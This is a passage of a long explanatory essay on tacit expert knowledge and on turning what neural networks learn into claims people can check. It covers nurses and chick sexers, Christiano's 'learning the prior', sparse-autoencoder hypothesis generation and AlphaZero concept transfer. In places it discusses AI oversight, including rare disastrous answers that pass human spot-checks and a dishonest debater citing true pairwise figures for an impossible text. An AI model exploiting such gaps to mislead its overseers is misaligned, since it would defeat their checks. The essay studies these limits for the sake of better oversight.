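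In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described experts who, when shown one of their own rules, would agree that it was true and then say that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't. Feigenbaum complained that the knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The number may be higher for some skills. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

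In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one with the help of a plant pathologist and had a program derive the other from about 300 diagnosed plants. On several hundred other plants, the program's rules ranked the correct disease first about 97 percent of the time, against about 72 percent for the expert's. The pathologist may well have diagnosed plants better than his rules did, since he had to put the weight of each symptom into words, and people seem to be bad at that. But the program also relied on expert knowledge, because experts had helped to draw up its list of symptoms.

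A 1970 study suggests that engineers can sometimes model an expert's judgement without interviewing the expert. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether 861 patients, who had been independently diagnosed, were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's own judgements, then used the formula on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the formulas' consistency, since people can reach different conclusions from the same file on different days.

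Rules drawn from interviews with experts sometimes worked well. Feigenbaum (1993), in *Tiger in a Cage*, wrote that expert systems often performed at a world-class level in narrow areas, though he was a founder of the field and not a neutral judge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought that expectations had become unrealistic, and used case studies to advise developers on which applications to attempt. Expert systems could do well where the relevant knowledge was narrow and people already put it into words, which makes a mechanic's ability to diagnose bearings by ear a worse candidate.

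### What people say about their own reasons

Experts may also give the wrong rules because they are wrong about how they decide. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

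Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their judgements, but instead infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about why people do things, and report that. In several of the experiments, outsiders who only heard the situation described gave the same explanations as the participants. The participants' explanations are therefore not evidence of introspection, since people without access to their thoughts could give them too.

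Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of such reports depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their account, people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task or just after it. Their reports become unreliable when they have to explain or generalise, or when the question is about something they never attended to. Someone working out 24 × 36 aloud will say 144, 720 and 864, which is good evidence of the steps they took, but a person who is asked how they know that 3 × 4 is 12 has no steps to report. People in the stocking study had to explain a choice they had already made, and its cause was the stocking's position, which they had presumably not attended to.

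The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would expect the mechanic to report "it was running hot" more accurately than "I condemned it because it was running hot". Ericsson and Simon's account also explains why experts are hard to interview. With practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps, so a trainee can often describe a procedure that a master can't. Similar doubts apply to language models' written reasoning, though the evidence about models has to come from the models.

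### Nurses who spotted infection early

Researchers who study experts at work have adapted their interviews to these limits. In the *critical decision method*, the interviewer asks about one real incident, builds a timeline of it, and goes back over each point where the expert's view changed. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) report in *Problem detection* that the interviewers ask what information people remember using rather than why they made their decisions.

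In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method to interview 19 nurses who looked after premature and sick newborns. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. Klein and colleagues retell one of the incidents.

An experienced nurse walking past an incubator noticed the baby inside. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes before was still bleeding. She fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once. The trainee nurse in charge of the baby had seen its temperature drop over four readings and had turned up the incubator's heat. Both nurses had the same readings, but only the experienced one recognised what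 they meant together.

The researchers drew up a list of cues and patterns from such incidents. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein report that a follow-up study with nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which were turned into a training programme that spread widely.

In a similar study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) examined how nurses recognize a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the newborns who get it. She interviewed 14 nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts and 5 with one to three years in intensive care. Each described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, and the interviewers then asked for a false alarm and a missed case. Militello divided the incidents into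 117 points at which a nurse's assessment had changed, and counted the cues at each level of concern. The nurses' accounts separated early signs from late ones, which textbooks did not do. One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, made the nurses watch more closely. Early gut signs together with signs of infection made them call a doctor or the charge nurse.

She was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. Two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. Or the interviews may have captured what competent nurses share and missed what makes the best ones better, since that may be hardest to put into words.

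These studies show that interviews can produce useful statements that nobody had written down, but not that the statements describe how the nurses decide. Klein and colleagues treat the results of such interviews as hypotheses, partly because memories can be distorted, and warn that turning experience into a list of cues often oversimplifies it. A hospital can still test each cue against blood results, whether or not the list accurately describes how nurses think.

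### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the sexes look nearly the same on the first day of life. Professional sexers squeeze the chick open at the vent, look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and get more than 98 percent right. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

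For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They showed him 18 pictures and asked him to circle the important part of each. They compared the circled areas and saw that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed with the distinction. Some sexers had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none could remember seeing a simple diagram in training.

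The researchers then showed the same pictures to 36 people who knew nothing about chicks, who averaged 60.5 percent correct. One group then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and scored 84 percent on a second attempt. The 16 people who got no instructions went from 59 to 54 percent. Five professionals scored 72 percent. Instruction also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Across pictures, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 after.

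This result doesn't show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and some made a hollow look like a bump. Live chicks also let a sexer vary the pressure and watch the bump move. When the pictures are weighted by how common each type is, the novices' expected accuracy is about 90 percent and the professionals' is 84 percent, but the professionals reported a best accuracy of 99.4 percent on live birds. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. Over 100 birds, a sexer who was right 90 percent of the time would have earned 90 cents and owed $3.50.

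The professionals said they reached 95 percent accuracy in about ten weeks on average, and then spent years learning the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of those types would speed this up, but they didn't test one.

Two features made this case unusually easy. A single contrast in shape was enough to sex most chicks, and an expert could circle it on a picture, which would not be possible for a judgement built from thousands of weak cues. The researchers could also check every answer, because the sex of each bird in the pictures was already known. Successful cases are probably easier to publish than failed interviews, so the literature may make tacit skill look easier to put into words than it is.

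### When to trust a judgement nobody can explain

Experts often cannot explain a judgement, and someone still has to decide whether to act on it. Klein had spent his career admiring expert intuition while Kahneman exposed its flaws, and they expected to disagree when they wrote an article together. Instead they agreed that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had enough practice to learn its regularities.

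The first condition is that the environment must be predictable enough for the available cues to have a stable, though not necessarily certain, relation to the outcome. Poker meets this condition because the better play wins more often over many hands, but the long-term price of a single share does not. The second condition is that the person must have had a chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

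An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgment is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain. He later called this the *illusion of validity*.

Nurses and chick sexers meet both conditions. Nurses get blood test results within days, and a sexer in doubt can have the bird cut open on the spot. But the conditions apply to each kind of judgement separately. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and may not know which are which. A nurse who is excellent at spotting infection may have no special ability to predict how the child will be doing in ten years, because she never learns the outcome.

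The pump model meets both conditions for its forecasts, because training gave it a clear answer after every day. It never received feedback on crack lengths, so the engineers would have no reason, based on these conditions, to trust a length it produced.

### A model in the place of the master

People have put chick sexing into words, but they may not be able to do the same for everything a network has learned, because the analogy between the two holds only in some respects.

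Trained networks are easier to study than human experts, whose time is limited. One of the laser's inventors lost a full year of development to conferences and lectures. Engineers can copy the pump model in minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original even if no one understands it. They can also run it on a million invented pumps, changing one reading at a time and recording every internal value, which nobody could do with Carlson. Goldberg's trick would help them less, because a model with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same readings every time, so a simpler formula may have little inconsistency to remove.

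Relational tacit knowledge has a clear counterpart in a model. The pump model's missing "last mile" is an example, since somebody could in principle report the crack length in a sentence, just as somebody could have written down the length of the laser's lead. A model that answers every question truthfully but volunteers nothing is like the laser scientist with his visitors. But the visitors could go home and see whether their laser worked, while engineers at the radioactive plant would notice nothing wrong if they had found the wrong internal value.

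Somatic tacit knowledge also has a counterpart in models, but there the limit is in the human reader. No one can print out what Carlson's brain does when he looks at a chick, whereas anyone with access to a network can print out its weights, which specify its behaviour completely. In that sense nothing in a model is tacit, yet people learn almost nothing from reading the printout. The *Introduction* (2014) to a book on tacit knowledge gives Collins's version of Polanyi's point as "strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful". A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 32 years to do a billion, and a large model may do many billions for a single answer. A clearer model or better tools could reduce the reader's difficulty.

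I don't think collective tacit knowledge has a useful counterpart in the pump model, which belongs to no society. Language models are a harder case, because they follow many social conventions, and it is open to dispute whether they share those conventions or only imitate them. Collins argued in 2010 that machines lack this kind of knowledge, but that was before there were language models trained on much of what people have written. The dispute matters less to an overseer than it might, because people already have this knowledge and can judge the results.

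Experts and the people who question them constantly rely on shared perception and language, and problems arise when these are missing. "Round" and "pointy" are poor descriptions, but they were enough of a hint for researchers who had the same kind of eyes and language as the sexers. Carlson could circle the bump because he and the researchers agreed on what counted as a part of the picture. If the pump model has only a looseness score that mixes cracks with worn bearings, nobody can circle an equivalent of the bump. The engineers would first have to work out what the model is distinguishing, and they may have no word for it.

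## Turning learned patterns into written claims that people can judge

Engineers who can't get an explanation from a trained model could look for a written one that gives predictions as good as the model's. Christiano proposed a way to do this, called *learning the prior*, in July 2020, a month after he introduced the idea of inaccessible information. He thought it could potentially solve the problem of inaccessible information. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version, called *imitative generalisation*, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

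A prior is what somebody believes before seeing the data, and people use it to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Neural networks have a similar bias, because training finds some programs more easily than others. Christiano worried that this bias has little to do with what a sensible person would conclude from the same data, so he wanted to replace it with human beliefs.

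### The algorithm

In the lease example, the archive D contains pairs (x, y), where x is the paperwork for one lease and y is whether the lease ended in court. D* is a set of new questions, including some that nobody can check, such as whether a certain landlord is running out of money. Z is a text, at its simplest a few pages of claims about leases and landlords. The aim is to find the Z that maximises

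log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Σ adds up the terms for every pair in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to the claims in Z before seeing the archive. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person gives to the actual outcome y after reading the paperwork x and taking Z as true. Z* is the text with the highest total.

1. A person or a model proposes a text Z.
2. People judge how plausible Z is. In practice they would compare pairs of texts, which is easier than naming a probability, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
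3. People take one lease at a time, assume that Z is true and predict the outcome. Another model learns to imitate these predictions, so it can score Z on the whole archive.
4. The search changes Z to raise the total. People keep judging the current versions so that the imitating models stay accurate.
5. People holding Z* answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A model learns to imitate these answers and handles the remaining questions.

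Z might include the claim that landlords who demand large deposits and file their accounts late are usually running out of money, and then tend to end up in court. People who read Z could then judge whether a landlord is solvent, even though nobody labelled any landlord as insolvent. However, Z might not mention money at all, because a text that linked large deposits and late accounts directly to court cases would predict those cases just as well. Readers would then have to infer the money problems from what they already know about landlords.

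The scheme improves on asking a model for an explanation. In Flint's example of a society without Newton, people could only check whether a description of the planets was short and plausible. With this scheme, they have to use the description to forecast the planets' motion, so a plausible description that gives bad forecasts gets a low total score.

### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, the labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds. They have a set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky is on snow, and a set of unlabelled photos, D*, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a lot of white in the bottom half of a picture means "husky", and then misclassify the huskies on grass.

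Suppose, for example, that D has 200 photos and the search is comparing two texts. Labellers using either text give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every photo.

| Text | Prior | log Prior | Fit to 200 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −10.3 | −14.9 |
| A husky is any picture with a mostly white bottom half | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −10.3 | −24.1 |

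The photos fit both texts equally well, so the labellers choose between them using their sense of how animal names work. The wolf description scores 9.2 higher on a natural-log scale, which means odds of 10,000 to 1. A labeller who has that description will recognise a husky on grass.

The fit to the data can still outweigh the human prior, because the prior enters the total once while the fit adds up over every photo. Suppose the wolf description is hard to apply, since other breeds also resemble wolves, and labellers using it give the correct label a probability of only 0.90. With the snow rule, which is easy to apply, they give it 0.99. Over 200 photos the snow rule totals −15.8 and the wolf description −25.7, so the search chooses the snow rule. Human judgement screens out a bad rule only if some sensible text predicts nearly as well.

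### How much a text can hold

That condition is hard to meet when knowledge is difficult to put into words. Barnes points out that explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples. People are at least good at seeing, but it is less clear how to help them follow written instructions about protein folding. The 10,000 weak cues that HCH would struggle to name would be just as hard to list in Z. Christiano also conceded that a person who had read a few pages would forecast worse than one who had spent years practising on D.

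His answer was to let Z grow far beyond what one person can read. Z could be a library, or a text of trillions of words that exists only as another model's outputs. People would consult the parts relevant to a question, using amplification or debate to help find them.

Barnes suggests making Z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". She compares the labeller to a blind person. A text for that person would have to explain how to find edges from individual pixels, but notes on existing detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats would make the task manageable. The notes could be false, because labelling the snow detector a husky detector would work equally well on D. Barnes hopes people would notice that the "husky" detector activates without input from the ear, tail or coat detectors, and would give that version of Z a low prior.

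Christiano's view later shifted in the same direction. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes him saying, about a year after his proposal, that Z would have to reflect the structure of the original network, and that he had moved away from using a separate model to output everything the network knows. He expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights. *Notes* asks whether the idea then becomes the same as "microscope AI", a proposal to study a trained network and learn from it without ever running it directly. If so, it would depend on people being able to understand a network's internals, the problem that a written Z was meant to avoid.

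### Judging many claims at once

People can easily say that the wolf description is more plausible than the snow rule, but giving a probability to a whole library is much harder. Small doubts add up over many claims, and the total also depends on how the claims relate to one another. Suppose a person is 99.9 percent sure of each of 500 claims. The chance that all of them are true is 61 percent if the claims are independent, 99.9 percent if they are either all true or all false, and 50 percent if at most one can be false. Nobody can keep 500 claims in mind to work out which case applies.

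Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argued in 2022 that if a generative model holds Z, Z's claims can't be sorted into largely unrelated groups and judged one group at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that such models usually represent sentences as points in a continuous space, where neighbouring points produce similar sentences. Irving imagined moving in tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence means nearly the same as the one before, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide them. *Notes* also describes an experiment in which a language model's intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical, but one was followed directly by its opposite. A Z containing both sentences would have zero probability.

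Irving also considered whether people could work out the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of small groups of claims. *Notes* shows with a four-sided die that this can fail. For the claims "the result is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4", the probability that any two are both true is 1/4, and so is the probability that all three are true. If "1 or 4" is replaced with "2 or 3", every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three claims can't all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore quote correct figures for every pair in support of an impossible text.

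Defenders of the scheme reply that people only need to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, not how probable the whole text is. That is easier, although changing one claim may affect many related ones. They also argue that no available prior is better than that of a person with plenty of help, who could always adopt the network's preferences if those seemed wiser. Irving thought researchers would have to learn when the shortcut fails, so they know how large a safety margin to leave. In a comment on *Notes*, he said he saw no way to convey a model's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption of this kind.

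### Searching and answering

Words, unlike a model's weights, can't be changed by small amounts, so a search over long texts has no gradient to follow. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people write candidate texts, training a model to imitate their writing process, and searching over that model's compact internal representations. Christiano considered this a hard but ordinary engineering problem.

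A search for one best text also discards the alternatives. Suppose the engineers at the radioactive plant think that a certain vibration comes from a cracked shaft with probability 0.6 and from a worn bearing with probability 0.4, and both explanations fit the sensor records equally well. The search will return the cracked shaft, and anyone who takes that as true will be far too confident in it. Christiano meant Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for an unknown quantity. *Notes* doubts that the published descriptions of the method do this, and reads them as selecting the single most probable text.

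Even with a good Z*, the model trained in the last step to imitate people might sometimes fail to do so. Suppose people check 1,000 answers and the model then gives 10,000 more. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous, the model has a 90 percent chance of passing the checks and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one disastrous answer afterwards. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that the scheme only controls average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

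According to *Notes*, Barnes said in an interview that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right.

### What the judges saw in a face

Experiments with real data have mostly worked in the opposite order, training a predictor first and then trying to put what it learned into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision, not whether the defendant was dangerous, from the pixels of the defendant's mugshot. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter.

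The researchers used a model that generates realistic faces to alter each face until the predicted chance of jail had changed as much as possible while the face otherwise stayed similar. Highlighting the pixels the network relied on wouldn't have explained much, since it marked almost the whole face when they tried it on a network that predicts age. Paid participants looked at pairs of these faces, guessed which one the network rated more likely to go to jail, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose to nearly 70 percent. They then wrote down what differed, and a sizeable share named the same feature, which the researchers called "well-groomed".

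Other participants rated real mugshots for grooming, and their ratings tracked the network's predictions. The researchers then trained a new predictor on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone and repeated the exercise. About 22 percent of the new comments described a heavy or full face. Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Ludwig and Mullainathan had participants name the patterns because researchers might see their own ideas in the pictures, as people do with ink blots.

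The table compares how well different predictors forecast the judges' decisions in 9,604 cases kept out of training. R² is the share of the variation in decisions that a predictor accounts for. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher score than a randomly chosen released one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each percentage is the amount by which a predictor's AUC exceeds 0.5, as a share of the amount by which the network's does.

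| Predictor | R² | Share of network's R² | AUC | Share of network's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the face | 0.0331 | 100% | 0.625 | 100% |
| "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" | 0.0061 | 18% | 0.553 | 42% |
| Demographics and four traits from earlier psychology | 0.0162 | 49% | 0.586 | 69% |
| All of these features plus people's own guesses | 0.0218 | 66% | 0.601 | 81% |

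The two new written claims kept 18 percent of the network's predictive power as measured by R², and 42 percent as measured by the gain in AUC. These figures are consistent because, for weak predictors, R² grows roughly with the square of the gain in AUC, and the square root of 18 percent is about 42 percent.

Some of the missing information was probably lost in measurement rather than in the wording. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14, and averaging several ratings removes only part of that noise. The researchers also stopped after two features, though they say the procedure could continue. Still, the claims describe little of the network itself. The two features account for about 6 percent of the variation in its predictions, and all the named features together account for 27 percent. The shares are also not strictly parts of what the network learned,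 because "heavy-faced" still helped to predict judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for the network's prediction.

Fifteen staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society also guessed which defendants judges had jailed. On 360 forecasts, they did about as well as the network, with an R² of 0.0165 against 0.0166. Combining the two gave 0.0338, about the sum of the two, so the staff and the network were evidently using different information. When the researchers asked the staff beforehand what influences judges, the only aspect of defendants' appearance they mentioned was race. They seem to have had tacit knowledge that neither the network nor the written features captured.

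### Letting a language model write the claims

Naming features with paid participants is slow and works only if they can see the difference. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that in such work the algorithm directs people's attention, but a person still has to formulate and name the hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the naming. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts whose outcomes are known, such as headlines and how many readers clicked on them.

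1. A language model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each list from a handful of features, chosen from a much larger stock. Because each text uses so few, single features often correspond to ideas that people recognise.
2. A regression that penalises the use of many features picks out the ones that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a chosen feature with texts that don't activate it, and writes a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

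Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the description can lose. Let Y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, Z whether the feature is active in a text, and Ẑ whether the written description fits the text. (This Z is a single feature, unlike Christiano's.) The separation S(Z) is the difference between the average outcome with the feature and without it, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. Then

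|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}.

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 5 percent of headlines, and 30 percent of those do well, compared with 10 percent of the others, so S(Z) = 0.20. If recall and precision are both 0.9, the limit on the loss of separation is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the description keeps a separation of at least 0.095, nearly half of the original. If they are both 0.8, the limit is 0.21, which is more than the original separation, so the description isn't guaranteed to keep any of it, although it may still predict well.

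On three real datasets (headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews), 45 of the 60 descriptions the method produced were statistically significant predictors of the outcome, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. Movva and colleagues also found relationships that earlier detailed studies of two of the datasets had missed. A description can be significant and still account for very little, so the number of significant descriptions doesn't measure what share of the accuracy they keep.

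A feature can also predict an outcome only because it is correlated with something else. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore adapts the second step so that researchers can control for known factors when selecting features. Engineers studying maintenance notes, for example, could look for features that predict breakdowns among pumps of the same age.

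Researchers have used similar tools to compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Grok 4's responses with GPT-5's and produces the hypothesis that Grok 4 more often asks users to clarify what they want, with a measured difference of 45.6 points. Other hypotheses in the paper concern backticks around code or punctuation at the ends of sentences. These may be accurate without being useful to an overseer.

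*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which would explain why other researchers have reported disappointing results with them. The engineers at the radioactive plant would need to discover unknown concepts, but readers could confirm each discovery above by looking at the texts or faces. A language model that examined a crack feature would have only sensor readings to describe. It might write "vibration rises sharply under load", which the engineers could test against tomorrow's readings. If someone added "because the shaft is cracked", the engineers could check only whether that sounded plausible and whether it helped them forecast breakdowns, and neither check would rule out a worn bearing.

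## Teaching people what a model has learned

People often learn skills that nobody has put into words, by copying someone competent and finding out when they are wrong. Engineers who can't get a usable description of a crack from a model could try learning from its answers in the same way. Researchers have tested this kind of teaching in chess and eye medicine, and Go players have taught themselves this way since 2017.

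### Finding unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess ideas from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program had and people lacked.

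AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In each position the search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line and assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v. They looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, that satisfies

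v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The inequality has to hold by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it.

Suppose a layer had three activations, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) on the rejected one. The weights v = (0, 1, 0) give 0.9 and 0.3, separating the two lines with a single activation. One of the real layers has 16,384 activations, and each v had to satisfy many such conditions at once. When AlphaZero seemed to choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the rejected line had to score higher.

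They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered the candidates twice.

1. **Teachability.** They found positions that illustrated a concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
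2. **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in the network's activations, first on AlphaZero's games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. Passing the second is weak evidence that an idea is new to people, since grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games.

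### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

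| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but these results imply at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

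The study also had no control group of grandmasters who attempted the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning the concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with so few puzzles the second set could easily have been less difficult. They also acknowledge that the first set may have just alerted the players to look for strange moves, although they think players at this level do that anyway. It would have helped to include a group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison Schut and colleagues made for the student network but not for people. They call the human study a proof of concept.

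In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later, and without that advance White would be losing.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but admit that it may not be clear what its example puzzles have in common. So the player may have learned something that the researchers could not fully put into words.

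### A difference that eye doctors had missed

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists hadn't known that these photographs revealed sex. The network's AUC was 0.97, so given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would correctly tell which was which 97 percent of the time.

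Dieck and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this result. Other networks have since come close. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a network with an AUC of 0.93, although it was right on only 78.6 percent of photographs from a separate eye clinic.

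Heat maps showed that Poplin's network relied mainly on the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They didn't show how these areas differed between the sexes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network and altered photographs until it classified them more strongly as male or female. The more "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used such pictures to list 14 possible differences, which they then measured in real eyes.

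Nine differences were statistically significant in a first set of 100 photographs, but only five remained so in a second set of 400. In the first set, men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second the gap shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Three of the five remaining differences were measures of a more extensive vessel network in men. The other two were more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina and a darker ring around the disc. All five differences were small. Even for the largest, the number of vessel junctions, a randomly chosen man would have more junctions than a randomly chosen woman only about 58 percent of the time.

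The researchers then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again. The ophthalmologists went from 51.6 to 65.9 percent correct and the novices from 52.0 to 66.2 percent. As with chick sexing, professional experience made little difference once somebody had found the signs.

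Picking the man from a pair tests the same ability AUC measures, so the scores are roughly comparable. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, so people did nearly as well as the network. But it was a weak model, trained on about 3,300 photographs, whereas Poplin's was trained on about 1.8 million. People trained on the signs were still far from 97 percent.

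In *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the study, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the gap to 100 percent indicates there are more differences to discover. The stronger networks support this, but the remaining information could consist of many tiny differences that nobody could use by eye. This study had no control group either. Everyone received both the signs and the practice, so some of the gain may have come from seeing 50 pairs with the answers.

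*Evolution of Oculomics*, a 2026 review, still lists sex among the things that human experts can't tell from retinal scans. Doctors have little reason to learn to tell, since they usually already know the patient's sex.

### Race in X-rays

Researchers had no signs to teach people for another surprising ability, predicting patients' self-reported race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Radiologists had widely assumed that the task was almost impossible.

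The researchers tried to find the cue by elimination. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained on a set of patients balanced for disease.

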